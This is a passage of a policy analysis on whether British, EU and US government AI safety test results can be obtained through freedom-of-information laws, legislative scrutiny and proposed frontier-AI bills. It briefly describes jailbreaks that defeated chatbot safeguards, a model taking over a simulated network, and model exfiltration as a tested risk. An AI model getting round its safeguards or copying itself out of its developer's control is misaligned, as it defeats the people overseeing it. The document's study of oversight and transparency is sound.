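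The Cabinet Office could also withhold the results by saying that it intends to publish them later. Section 22 allows this if the plan existed before the request and the delay is reasonable. The Department for Work and Pensions used this argument to withhold a list of AI tools that it planned to put on a public register. The ICO (2025) rejected the argument and gave the department 30 days to release the list, apart from entries it had already published. Unlike a list of tools, test results could also be covered by section 22A, which protects unfinished research if early release would harm the research or the people and bodies involved. That exemption might justify a delay while UK AISI checks its figures, but it would not cover a test that the institute never meant to write up for the public.

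### The AI Office's power to test models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can ask developers for the documents they must keep about their models, as Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU AI Act’s disclosure requirements and legal privilege* explains. Article 92 lets the Commission test a model if these documents don't settle whether its developer is complying, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

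The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. The Commission can demand a model's weights and source code, and the same access as the developer's own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would record what the testers do, whereas UK AISI has to request this. Outside experts may carry out the tests but must keep what they learn confidential. The Commission has to consider any contracts they have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

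The regulation does not require anyone to publish an evaluation, but its rules on developer review settle some questions that the known descriptions of the British and American agreements leave open. These rules apply once the Commission opens a case that could end in a fine. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission can require the developer to justify each claim of secrecy, supply a redacted copy, and provide a brief, publishable description of what each redaction hides. If the developer does not do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

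When the Commission and a company disagree about disclosing a passage, the Commission decides. It tells the company what it intends to disclose and allows a week for objections. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and release the passage no sooner than a week after notifying the company. The company could presumably ask a court to intervene during that week. It could not stop the release by staying silent or threatening to withhold its next model, because access is compulsory.

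The AI Office does not appear to have published any evaluation under Article 92, which is unsurprising because the power is only four months old. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Claude Mythos 5 by agreement with Anthropic in September 2026 after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### Confidentiality and access to EU documents

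Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of "information and data obtained in carrying out their tasks". The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, mentions trade secrets, source code, inspections, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. This duty is broader than section 41 of the UK FOI Act because the information need not come from someone else, so it could cover a score that the AI Office measured itself. But the duty exists to protect interests such as those listed, so a fact whose disclosure would harm none of them should not become secret just because the AI Office discovered it.

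Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it, so the transcripts of a test may be gone by the time someone asks for them. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings. For example, Article 78 would not prevent the AI Office from alerting hospitals if it found a dangerous weakness in a model they were using.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change Article 78. The amending regulation, available on EUR-Lex, requires the AI Office to publish some of its decisions about AI systems, including the names of the parties and any penalties. This duty does not cover evaluations of models, because an AI system is a product such as a chatbot, while Article 92 concerns the model inside it.

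Anyone who wants an evaluation would have to request it under Regulation 1049/2001, which governs access to EU institutions' documents. The right belongs to EU citizens and to people and organisations based in the EU, as the European Commission notes, so it is narrower than the British one. The institution has 15 working days to reply and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. The department that houses the AI Office extended the deadline even for a request that produced a harmless set of slides about the AI Act, according to the correspondence in *AI Act presentation* (2025).

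Article 78 of the AI Act does not cancel the right of access to documents under Regulation 1049/2001, so the Commission has to apply the two laws together. Under the regulation, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations, without weighing the public interest. It must also protect commercial interests and the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It should normally consult the company about documents the company supplied, and release any parts that no exception covers.

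The EU courts let the Commission presume that the whole file is confidential in certain kinds of case, so it can refuse a request without examining each document. These cases include merger control, state aid and cartel investigations, according to EU Law Analysis (2025), which criticises the presumptions as legally doubtful because the regulation calls for each document to be examined individually. The courts do not seem to have decided whether a presumption covers evaluations under the AI Act. The Commission could argue that it should, because the July 2026 rules restrict access to the file even for the company under investigation, much as competition law does.

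A case about medicines is more favourable to people requesting test results. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a company's report on a drug trial, and held that the agency did not have to presume that such reports were confidential. The company had to explain how releasing particular passages would harm it. A safety test of a model that people already use looks more like a drug trial than a merger. But the medicines agency wanted to release the report, and a court might be less demanding if the AI Office wanted to refuse.

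### What the Code of Practice asks developers to publish

Developers publish some test results under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which came out in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Most of the leading American developers signed it that summer, although Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect", and a company that follows one is not legally presumed to comply with the Act.

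Under the safety chapter, companies give the AI Office a full report on each model that poses systemic risks, including how they tested it and why they consider the risks acceptable. They also publish a summary with high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards. They can remove anything from the summary that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They need to publish it only as far as is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, which gives them considerable discretion.

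A developer could meet this request with a document much like its existing system card. Under the code, it does not have to publish a government tester's findings, but the full version for the AI Office should include available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. If outside evaluators include government testers, the developer could give the AI Office a private report by UK AISI, provided that the testing agreement permitted it.

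### A failed safeguard under both systems

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot that should refuse to help people break into computers. Government testers try a jailbreak that researchers have published, and it works in 40 of 50 attempts. CyberScoop reports a real case in which Anthropic's work with government testers exposed a jailbreak so severe that a patch would not have been enough, and the company rebuilt its whole system of safeguards.

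If UK AISI made the discovery, it would tell the developer privately. Its file might contain the score, the wording of the jailbreak, the developer's explanation of why its filter failed, and a note advising a minister. A journalist might then ask the Cabinet Office for the file.

The company's explanation would almost certainly stay secret under section 41, and the note to the minister would probably fall under section 35. The jailbreak is already public, so the Cabinet Office could tell the journalist where to find it. But criminals may not know that it works on this chatbot, so officials could use section 31 to withhold that information and the score until the developer repairs the safeguard.

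After the repair, section 43 would be the main obstacle to releasing the score. The developer could argue that customers might leave if they learned how badly the old safeguard had performed. That is a real commercial harm, but customers also have a strong interest in knowing, and the journalist could quote the government's original promise in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that the institute would "make its work available to the world". The journalist would have a reasonable chance of eventually getting the score, but it could take a long time. Elsbury waited nearly 20 months for a tribunal to order HMRC to give a proper answer.

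If the AI Office made the same discovery, it could order the developer to give it whatever access it needed to find the cause, and it could warn other authorities immediately. The developer might update the public summary of its model report, perhaps to say that some known attacks had succeeded before it strengthened its filters, but the code would not require it to mention the 40 successes.

A journalist based in the EU could request the evaluation under Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission would almost certainly refuse while the investigation was open. Once the investigation closed, it would have to consider the developer's commercial interests and any overriding public interest, unless the courts had allowed it to presume that the whole file was confidential. The new duty to publish decisions would probably not help, because a general chatbot that assists with hacking may break none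 of the rules for AI systems, and the duty to control systemic risks applies to the model rather than the system. The Commission could fine the developer for failing in that duty and could also announce the fine, but the July 2026 rules would not require the announcement to include the score.

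## What legislatures can find out

Legislatures have more ways than the public to obtain government test results. Their members can question ministers, hold hearings, receive secret briefings, send in auditors, demand documents and attach conditions to funding. So far, British and American lawmakers have mostly asked which models officials test and under what rules, and officials have told them little in public about particular results. The table shows what is publicly known, but some briefings and requests may have stayed private.

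| Tool | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | Totals, companies' names and occasionally a model's name | No formal equivalent, so members of Congress write letters |
| Committee hearings | A minister confirmed tests of recent models from three companies | No known hearing on CAISI's unpublished results |
| Closed or classified briefings | In September 2026, a committee was still trying to arrange a meeting with UK AISI | No known public account of test results from one |
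| Audit offices | No known audit of test results | The Government Accountability Office tested four companies' chatbots itself and published its findings |
| Subpoenas or orders for papers | No known use | No known use |
| Conditions on funding | No known use | No known use |

### Written questions in Britain

Ministers answer MPs' written questions in public, but they can decline to give the information. On 2 January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI access to their latest models before launch, as Google DeepMind had disclosed doing with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests or can access, because of "commercial and security sensitivities", according to Parallel Parliament.

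The minister refused to discuss the kind of fact that Google DeepMind had already made public about its own model. The question was about models that had already been released, so an answer could not have given away a launch date, and it would not have revealed any test results. The one good defence of a blanket refusal is that if the minister had confirmed access for three companies and stayed silent about the fourth, people could have guessed that the fourth had not cooperated. But MPs can't judge whether a voluntary scheme works unless they know which companies take part.

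Other answers have mostly given totals. In November 2024, officials said the institute had tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). In October 2025, Narayan put the total at over 30. An answer in April 2026 named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies and gave the same total, although the institute had published findings on a new Claude model since October. In March 2026, Narayan wrote that the tests had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities. An MP could not tell from these answers whether one model was safer than another, or whether developers had fixed the problems.

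Ministers sometimes name models. On 16 June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had examined Mythos and Fable before Anthropic released them, when few other organisations could, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). The minister was defending Britain's record on AI security four days after the American government had forced Anthropic to take both models offline. Anthropic's system card had already described some of the institute's findings, so the minister revealed no secret. But the same was true of Gemini 3 in January. Ministers seem to decide case by case, which lets them mention access when it reflects well on the government and decline to discuss it at other times.

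### What select committees have asked for

Select committees are groups of MPs who examine a department or a subject. The most detailed known request for UK AISI's results came in May 2024, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). *Politico* had reported that only Google DeepMind had let the institute test a model before release. The committee asked the government to list the models the institute had tested before release, describe how it had tested them, and summarise what it had found. It also asked whether any developers had changed their models as a result or refused to, and which developers had denied access and why.

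The new government did not reply until January 2025, after a general election. According to Whittaker in *Governance of AI*, it said that many details of the institute's work with developers were commercially sensitive and could not be published. By then, the British and American institutes had published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The committee could read about the tests of those two models and many of the results, but could not learn from the reports what the companies had changed or refused to change.

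That omission matters because the government often defends the institute by citing changes that developers make. In the April 2026 answer, it credited the institute's findings with "tangible changes" to models before deployment. To check this, MPs would need at least a few examples of what the testers found and what the company then did. A developer could reasonably object to publishing details of a weakness it had not fixed, but that objection would not apply to most of the weaknesses it had fixed.

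MPs can press a minister at a hearing in a way that a written question does not allow. At a session on 8 July 2026, the MP Charlie Maynard said that the institute was not testing "any of these models". Narayan corrected him, saying that the institute could evaluate closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. Maynard asked whether that meant all their models or only some. Narayan replied that for recent releases the institute had evaluated "all the core frontier models" from those companies (Business and Trade Committee, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, transcript, 2026).

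This answered roughly half of the question Narayan had refused to answer in January. MPs now knew about OpenAI and Anthropic, but not about xAI or Meta. The answer did no visible harm to security or to the companies, which suggests Narayan could have given at least part of it six months earlier.

Maynard then raised the limits of particular tests. The institute had been unable to verify how well the final configuration of GPT-5.5 worked, and it had only interim results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, said they were "present in the safety cards", and offered to send the committee more detail. But a model can appear in a system card even if the testers ran out of time, so this did not answer Maynard's point. Narayan also said that the institute first sees models "well before deployment".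 The committee could check this by asking when the institute received each model and when the model launched.

The same committee had trouble meeting the testers. It asked for a meeting in July, but the institute did not respond until early September, and then proposed a date when MPs would be away at the party conferences. The chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*) and asked for a reply by 15 September. The institute had a difficult summer, with a serious incident in its own cyber tests and a move to the Cabinet Office. Even so, it was slow compared with the Governor of the Bank of England, who took two weeks to answer the Treasury Committee's letter of 25 June on frontier AI and cybersecurity (Bailey (2026)).

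The breakup of the science department in July also made it less clear who should scrutinise the institute, because most select committees follow a particular department. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to three secretaries of state to ask where the department's work would go, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). In September, its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests, and what reporting requirements apply to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Onwurah planned to publish the reply, which prevents a minister from satisfying the committee with a private assurance.

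A select committee has little power to force a department to hand over a document. In practice, the committee would need the whole House of Commons to vote for an order, and a government with a majority can usually defeat one.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, made up of nine MPs and peers, reads classified material. It oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, along with some intelligence work elsewhere in government. UK AISI does not appear to be on the published list of bodies the committee oversees, and the committee does not seem to have reported on the institute's test results. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office does not necessarily bring it under the committee's oversight, because the committee's remit covers only parts of that department.

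The committee could still ask GCHQ which findings it had received and what it had done about them. Narayan told MPs in July that the institute shares its understanding of models with national security agencies and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre. The committee might not be able to pass the answers on to other MPs, because the Prime Minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports before Parliament sees them. The published versions normally mark the cuts with asterisks.

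### Letters from Congress

Congress has a legal advantage over the public because US FOIA does not authorise agencies to withhold information from Congress. The Justice Department applies this only to requests from Congress itself or its committees, and treats a member acting alone much like any other requester. Most of the known requests about AI testing have come from individual senators, in letters that officials can ignore.

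Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June, 17 days after news broke that CAISI had been told to stop publishing reports. He released the letter on 30 June. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He supported the National Security Agency's role in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI. In his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he called for publication to resume, but in the letter he asked only that officials allow it "to the extent possible".

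In his letter, Budd did not ask to see unpublished findings or set a deadline for a reply. CAISI later published reports on Chinese models, the kind of work he had praised, but nothing public links them to his letter. Budd, a Republican senator, openly disagreed with the halt, but his letter does not seem to have ended it.

On 3 August, five Democratic senators (Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) used the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to put nine questions to six senior officials. They asked how the government decides that a model is too dangerous, which agencies take part, what CAISI's role is, and how a company can challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days of receipt, with a classified annex if necessary.

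The senators were reacting to the Commerce Department's June order that Anthropic cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic shut down both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. Officials first justified the order by citing an undisclosed security concern, which the senators wrote was later described as "a narrow jailbreak finding". The senators did not ask for the test finding itself, but asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from a danger that justified restrictions. They also argued that officials must keep Congress informed when using powers Congress delegated to them, including export controls.

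At the end of October, the White House was still withholding the entire framework from Protect Democracy. The senators may have learned something in private, but their letter had not made the rules public. As members of the minority party, they could not normally issue a subpoena without Republican support.

The pressure became more bipartisan in September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed Senate leaders to vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, as quoted in Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before a six-week recess that ran past the November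 election. President Trump also remained opposed to regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

The day after Solender's report, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation told Senate leaders that "neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight" into what the models can do (ARI (2026)). This is exaggerated, since any senator can read UK AISI's reports or a company's system card. But it is more accurate for CAISI's tests of American models, which the government has hardly described since 2024.

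In October, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds asked the administration to give CAISI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also wanted the centre and the national laboratories to be able to test models independently, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. More testing would give Congress more to ask about but would not by itself give members access to the results.

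### Auditors, subpoenas and money

The Government Accountability Office avoided the argument about who owns CAISI's results by testing public chatbots itself. But auditors who test public products can't tell Congress what an unreleased model can do, or what it would do without safeguards. They would have to examine CAISI's files to find that out. They have a legal right to see most agency records and can sue if an agency refuses, with exceptions for some intelligence and internal government material.

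An audit could answer some of the remaining questions. Auditors could count how many of CAISI's evaluations found a serious weakness, check how often developers fixed it before launch, and publish the totals without naming any models. Legislators would get figures checked by someone outside CAISI, and the companies' confidential information would stay private.

A subpoena is stronger, because a committee can go to court or hold an official in contempt if the official doesn't comply. The committee's chair or a majority of its members must usually approve a subpoena, so the president's party can block one when it controls the chamber. The president can also claim executive privilege, and a court case could easily last longer than the model is in use.

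Congress could instead make funding depend on disclosure, for example by requiring CAISI to give a committee a summary of each completed test before the centre receives part of its $10 million budget. This is harder to do with the August 2026 framework, because Congress has fewer occasions to demand something in return when officials do not ask for new money. The executive order relies on money that agencies already have, and the Treasury did not specifically request funds for the related cybersecurity clearinghouse in the 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service.

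Laws that expire also give Congress some leverage. The clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, depends on the 2015 information-sharing law, and members could have refused to renew that law until officials showed them the programme's terms. But refusing would have put at risk the legal protection for all companies that share information about cyberattacks, including many with no connection to AI.

### State lawmakers

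State legislators have even less access than Congress, because the federal government does not answer to them. Josh Becker, a California state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, described the effects in a statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit (Becker (2026), in *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*). His complaint is about the federal rules, not any test results.

California was considering a bill, SB 813, to create a commission on AI standards and a system for approving private organisations that check models for safety. Developers could choose whether to take part. The checks might cover cybersecurity, a model's autonomy, and exfiltration, which can mean a model copying itself out of the company's control. Becker believed that the federal framework covered some of the same ground. He wanted to know whether California should adopt the federal approach, add to it or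 depart from it, but no member of the legislature was allowed to read the framework.

Becker also feared that the federal government might try to override the state's law. Congress had declined to block state AI laws, most visibly in a 99–1 Senate vote in 2025, but federal officials had reportedly argued that some of these laws were invalid. He could not tell employers and workers in his district whether a shutdown like Anthropic's might happen again, or what would trigger one.

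A voluntary federal framework probably threatens California's SB 813 less than Becker implies. It would not normally override a state law, and because SB 813 is voluntary too, a developer could avoid a conflict by staying out of one scheme. Duplicate testing is a clearer practical problem. If the federal government and a California organisation both tested whether a model could attack a water system, the developer might have to prepare two versions of much the same test. Legislators who could read the federal rules could accept the federal result instead.

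Becker contrasted the secrecy of the White House framework with his own state's handling of SB 813. Consumer groups opposed an earlier version of the bill that linked certification to legal liability. Legislators removed that provision in public, and the groups withdrew their opposition. Nobody outside the federal government and the invited companies could have objected to a similar provision in the White House framework.

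His statement came too late to help with the votes. He signed it on 30 August, but Protect Democracy filed it on 1 September, the day after California's deadline for passing most bills. Becker had anticipated this and argued that the state would still need the framework when it put any new law into effect.

### Whether closed briefings are enough

Officials can argue that legislators don't need published results if they can hear them in private. A closed briefing can include the wording of an attack, intelligence about likely attackers and an unreleased model's launch date. Developers may speak more frankly when their competitors aren't listening. The five senators accepted part of this argument when they offered to receive a classified annex. For Anthropic's models, a private briefing may have been the only safe way to show members the jailbreak while it still worked.

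Legislators have to rely heavily on the people who brief them. If officials told a committee in a closed briefing that a model had taken over a simulated company network, as Claude Mythos Preview did, a member who did not know that the network had no defenders might leave far too alarmed. If officials said only that the model had failed a test on industrial controls, the same member might leave too reassured, not knowing that the model got stuck before it reached the controls.

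Few legislators have staff who could spot such omissions. When the science committee published its 2024 report, its team included three specialists and a fellow from Parliament's science office, who had to cover the whole work of a department. UK AISI, by comparison, has more than a hundred technical staff. Outside researchers can help with an open hearing by sending questions beforehand and checking the answers afterwards, but members usually can't show material from a classified briefing to anyone without clearance, even an expert.

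Members also can't publicly use what they learn in closed briefings. Maynard could challenge a minister about the tests of GPT-5.5 because the limits of those tests were not secret. If he had learned of those limits in a closed briefing, he could not have raised them in the hearing, and Narayan would not have had to respond. A senator who learned in a classified session that a popular model had a serious weakness could press officials privately, but could not explain to voters or most colleagues why the law should change.

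Closed briefings work best for details that would help an attacker, and much less well as the only source of findings. A committee could ask for details of the attack in private and for a short public statement of the model tested, the conditions, the result and whether the developer had fixed the problem. It could also ask the audit office to check the statement against the full file. Members could then quote the statement, and state legislators like Becker, who would probably not be invited to the briefing, could read it.

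## Rules that would require or limit publication

Legislators can pass laws requiring test results to be published, instead of requesting them by letter. California, New York and Illinois have enacted transparency and incident-reporting laws for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Congress has several bills on the same subject. Most of these rules concern what developers publish about their own models or what private assessors find, and few would require a government testing body to publish anything.

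### The laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. If a developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, the report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The act does not specifically require the report to include the evaluators' own findings. If CAISI got past a model's safeguards, the developer could probably comply by stating that outside evaluators took part and summarising only its own tests.

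SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that quoted one favourable sentence from a private CAISI report and left out a serious warning might break this rule, but the state's attorney general would have to learn about the warning before taking action.

SB 53 lets the developer decide what to redact. It may remove trade secrets, material that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity, and anything another law forbids it to disclose. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law has no procedure for challenging a redaction. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but a customer who suspects excessive redaction can do little except complain to that office.

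The rules for reports to the state are stricter about confidentiality. Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the largest developers also send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 exempts both kinds of report from the state's public-records law, so a requester can't challenge the withholding of individual pages, as they could with a CAISI report under US FOIA. From 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated annual report on incidents, much like UK AISI's *Trends Report*.

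New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so developers covered by it will also make their own redactions, on much the same grounds. The main differences are a shorter, 72-hour deadline for incident reports and a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will oversee developers and issue annual reports. New York's general records law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and information that could endanger someone's life or safety, so the incident reports are unlikely to become public in full.

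### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed publication rules before Congress are in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four other members, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, so some of the July clauses may have changed. The July text sets different rules for companies depending on their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

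| Document | Who has to provide it | When the public can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model, including the results of risk assessments | Every frontier developer | By the time of release |
| Audit of whether the company follows its own safety framework | Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Within 30 days of the company receiving it, once a year |
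| Outside assessment of whether the company's safety measures are adequate | Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Within 30 days of the company receiving it, at least every six months |
| Order to suspend or restrict a model | The commerce secretary | When the order becomes final |

The outside assessments most closely resemble the work of CAISI and UK AISI. Private bodies called independent verification organisations would carry them out under a government licence. The assessor would have to send its report to the company and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security at the same time, so the company would have no formal chance to soften the text before officials see it. A testing agreement with developer review might give it that chance. The assessor would also have to describe any material limit on its access or scope of work, so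 readers could learn that the company had denied it access to a particular model.

The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove text only as "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its methods of preventing risks, public safety, national security or personal information. It must describe what it removed and explain why.

The under secretary, the US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme can object that a redaction is too broad. The under secretary then has 30 days to decide and can read the full report in private. This improves on SB 53, because someone other than the developer makes the final decision. But a journalist or customer can't request a review directly and would have to persuade one of these officials to object. The July text gives the company no specific right to appeal the decision, though the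 company could probably sue under general administrative law. A company that fails to publish properly could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill requires publication of an assessor's regular reports but not its supplementary ones. An assessor must send a supplementary report to the company and the under secretary within seven days of learning something that invalidates its last favourable report. The public might therefore get the favourable report in a month but wait much longer to learn that it is no longer valid.

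Freedom-of-information requests would not fill this gap, because the July text exempts the assessments and their supporting material from US FOIA. The clause may have a drafting problem, because a secrecy law passed since 2009 normally has to cite Exemption 3 specifically to qualify under it, and this clause cites only US FOIA as a whole. A judge might well enforce it anyway, since Congress's intention is clear. The clause also doesn't cover reports of safety incidents, which fall under a different part of the bill. Officials must restrict access to those reports, but they could refuse a request for one only under the ordinary exemptions, such as the one for confidential commercial information. California protects its incident reports more firmly.

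A developer that releases a new model under confidentiality terms for security reasons could also delay publishing its report on the model. It would have to give the report to the under secretary by that release, and publish it when the model first becomes available without those terms. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, might have qualified for this delay.

### Orders to withdraw a model

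The FRONTIER Act would require the government to publish some of its findings when it restricts a model. The commerce secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in one incident. The secretary could start with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would require a written statement of the facts and reasons, and sometimes a technical assessment.

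Four congressional committees would receive a copy of any order within three days, unclassified as far as possible, with a classified annex if necessary. The company could ask for a hearing, where officials would have to hand over everything they relied on. It could then challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. The public would get the final order with its redactions explained.

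These rules would have changed the events of June 2026, when the government used export controls to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline and gave few details. The July text would stop officials from using another law to restrict a model for this kind of danger. If the jailbreak had met the bill's high threshold, the committees would have learned the basis for the decision within days. The public might still have learned very little, because the secretary would have to publish a decision to lift a provisional order early, but nobody would have to publish anything if the order expired after 45 days.

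Congress would also receive a report twice a year on how the secretary had used these powers. Starting by January 2028, it would receive an annual report on safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form. The bill does not require CAISI to tell Congress or the public about its ordinary tests.

### The other bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the July bill as the core frontier-model rules from that draft, which ran to 269 pages and covered many subjects. The draft would also have given CAISI a basis in statute, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and created a voluntary federal programme for testing models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A rule on publishing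 government findings would have fitted naturally in that programme. The July bill left the programme out, so its publication rules cover private assessors, while the government's own tests remain under voluntary agreements.

The July bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing the results and methods of tests for catastrophic risk, so California's publication rules would have been at risk. But according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compared the three main proposals in early December, none of them would override stronger state laws. A state could therefore require more publication than Congress does.

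Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Even if the test results stayed secret, the public would know that the regulator had approved any model that was released. But customers would not know whether it had passed easily or after a long argument about its safeguards. If neither the company nor the regulator announced a refusal, outsiders would have no way to judge whether the regulator was too strict. Rules for publishing the regulator's reasons therefore matter at least as much under this system as rules for publishing scores.

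The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release or internal use. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "increased transparency from frontier labs" but does not mention publishing the evaluators' findings. These evaluators would see more of a company's secrets than CAISI does now, and would probably have stricter confidentiality duties. Without a clear rule for separating results from trade secrets, the bill could make government testing far better without letting anyone outside read the results. The sponsors are still asking for comments, so they have time to add such a rule.

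Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. All three proposals will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

Hashim and colleagues report that the president's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If no law requires the companies to publish the auditors' reports, they will presumably settle whether to publish them in private contracts, much as they do in testing agreements.

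### Strengthening CAISI without a duty to publish

Transformer's July article on CAISI discussed three ways to strengthen the centre: raising its budget, moving it elsewhere in government, and establishing it permanently in law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a separate bill, would establish the centre in law and raise its budget to $20 million. The House Science Committee's text (2026) would give the commerce secretary 60 days to set up the centre within NIST.

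A legal basis would make it harder for an administration to abolish the centre, and Transformer argued that it would give some protection from political influence. But it would not have prevented the halt in June, because officials could also tell a permanent centre to stop publishing unless Congress made publication a legal duty. A short clause would be enough, such as one requiring the centre to publish an unclassified summary of every test on a released model within 60 days. The president could not cancel that duty by instruction, though officials could still redact the summaries until they were nearly useless.

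### What can be learned from cloud security

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, an October 2026 Federation of American Scientists paper on Executive Order 14409, proposes less publication than any of the bills. Liu objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu wants the Defense Department to bring in federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as assessors. These centres don't depend on money from developers and already have secure facilities. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access.

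These criteria are rules for who gets early access to a model, and the proposal would leave the test results classified. A water company could find out whether it qualified, but its customers would not learn what the model could do to a water system.

Liu compares the proposed division of work to FedRAMP, the programme that checks whether online services are secure enough for federal agencies to use. Under the traditional FedRAMP process, an accredited outside assessor tests the service and writes a detailed report, and a government agency decides whether to authorise the service. A public website lists the authorised services, but the detailed security reports go only to people who need them.

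FedRAMP publishes which cloud products passed but keeps the details of their weaknesses confidential. This approach would suit frontier models well in one respect, because a report on how to get past a model's safeguards would help a hacker in much the same way as a report on a cloud service's weaknesses. Officials could do something similar for AI by publishing the name and version of each model they had assessed, with the date of the assessment.

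The comparison with FedRAMP works less well for the verdict, because FedRAMP's security requirements are public and a buyer can look up what "authorised" means. The threshold for a covered frontier model is classified, and crossing it means that a model has dangerous abilities. A public list of covered models would show which models had such abilities, but not what the abilities were or whether the company's safeguards had dealt with them.

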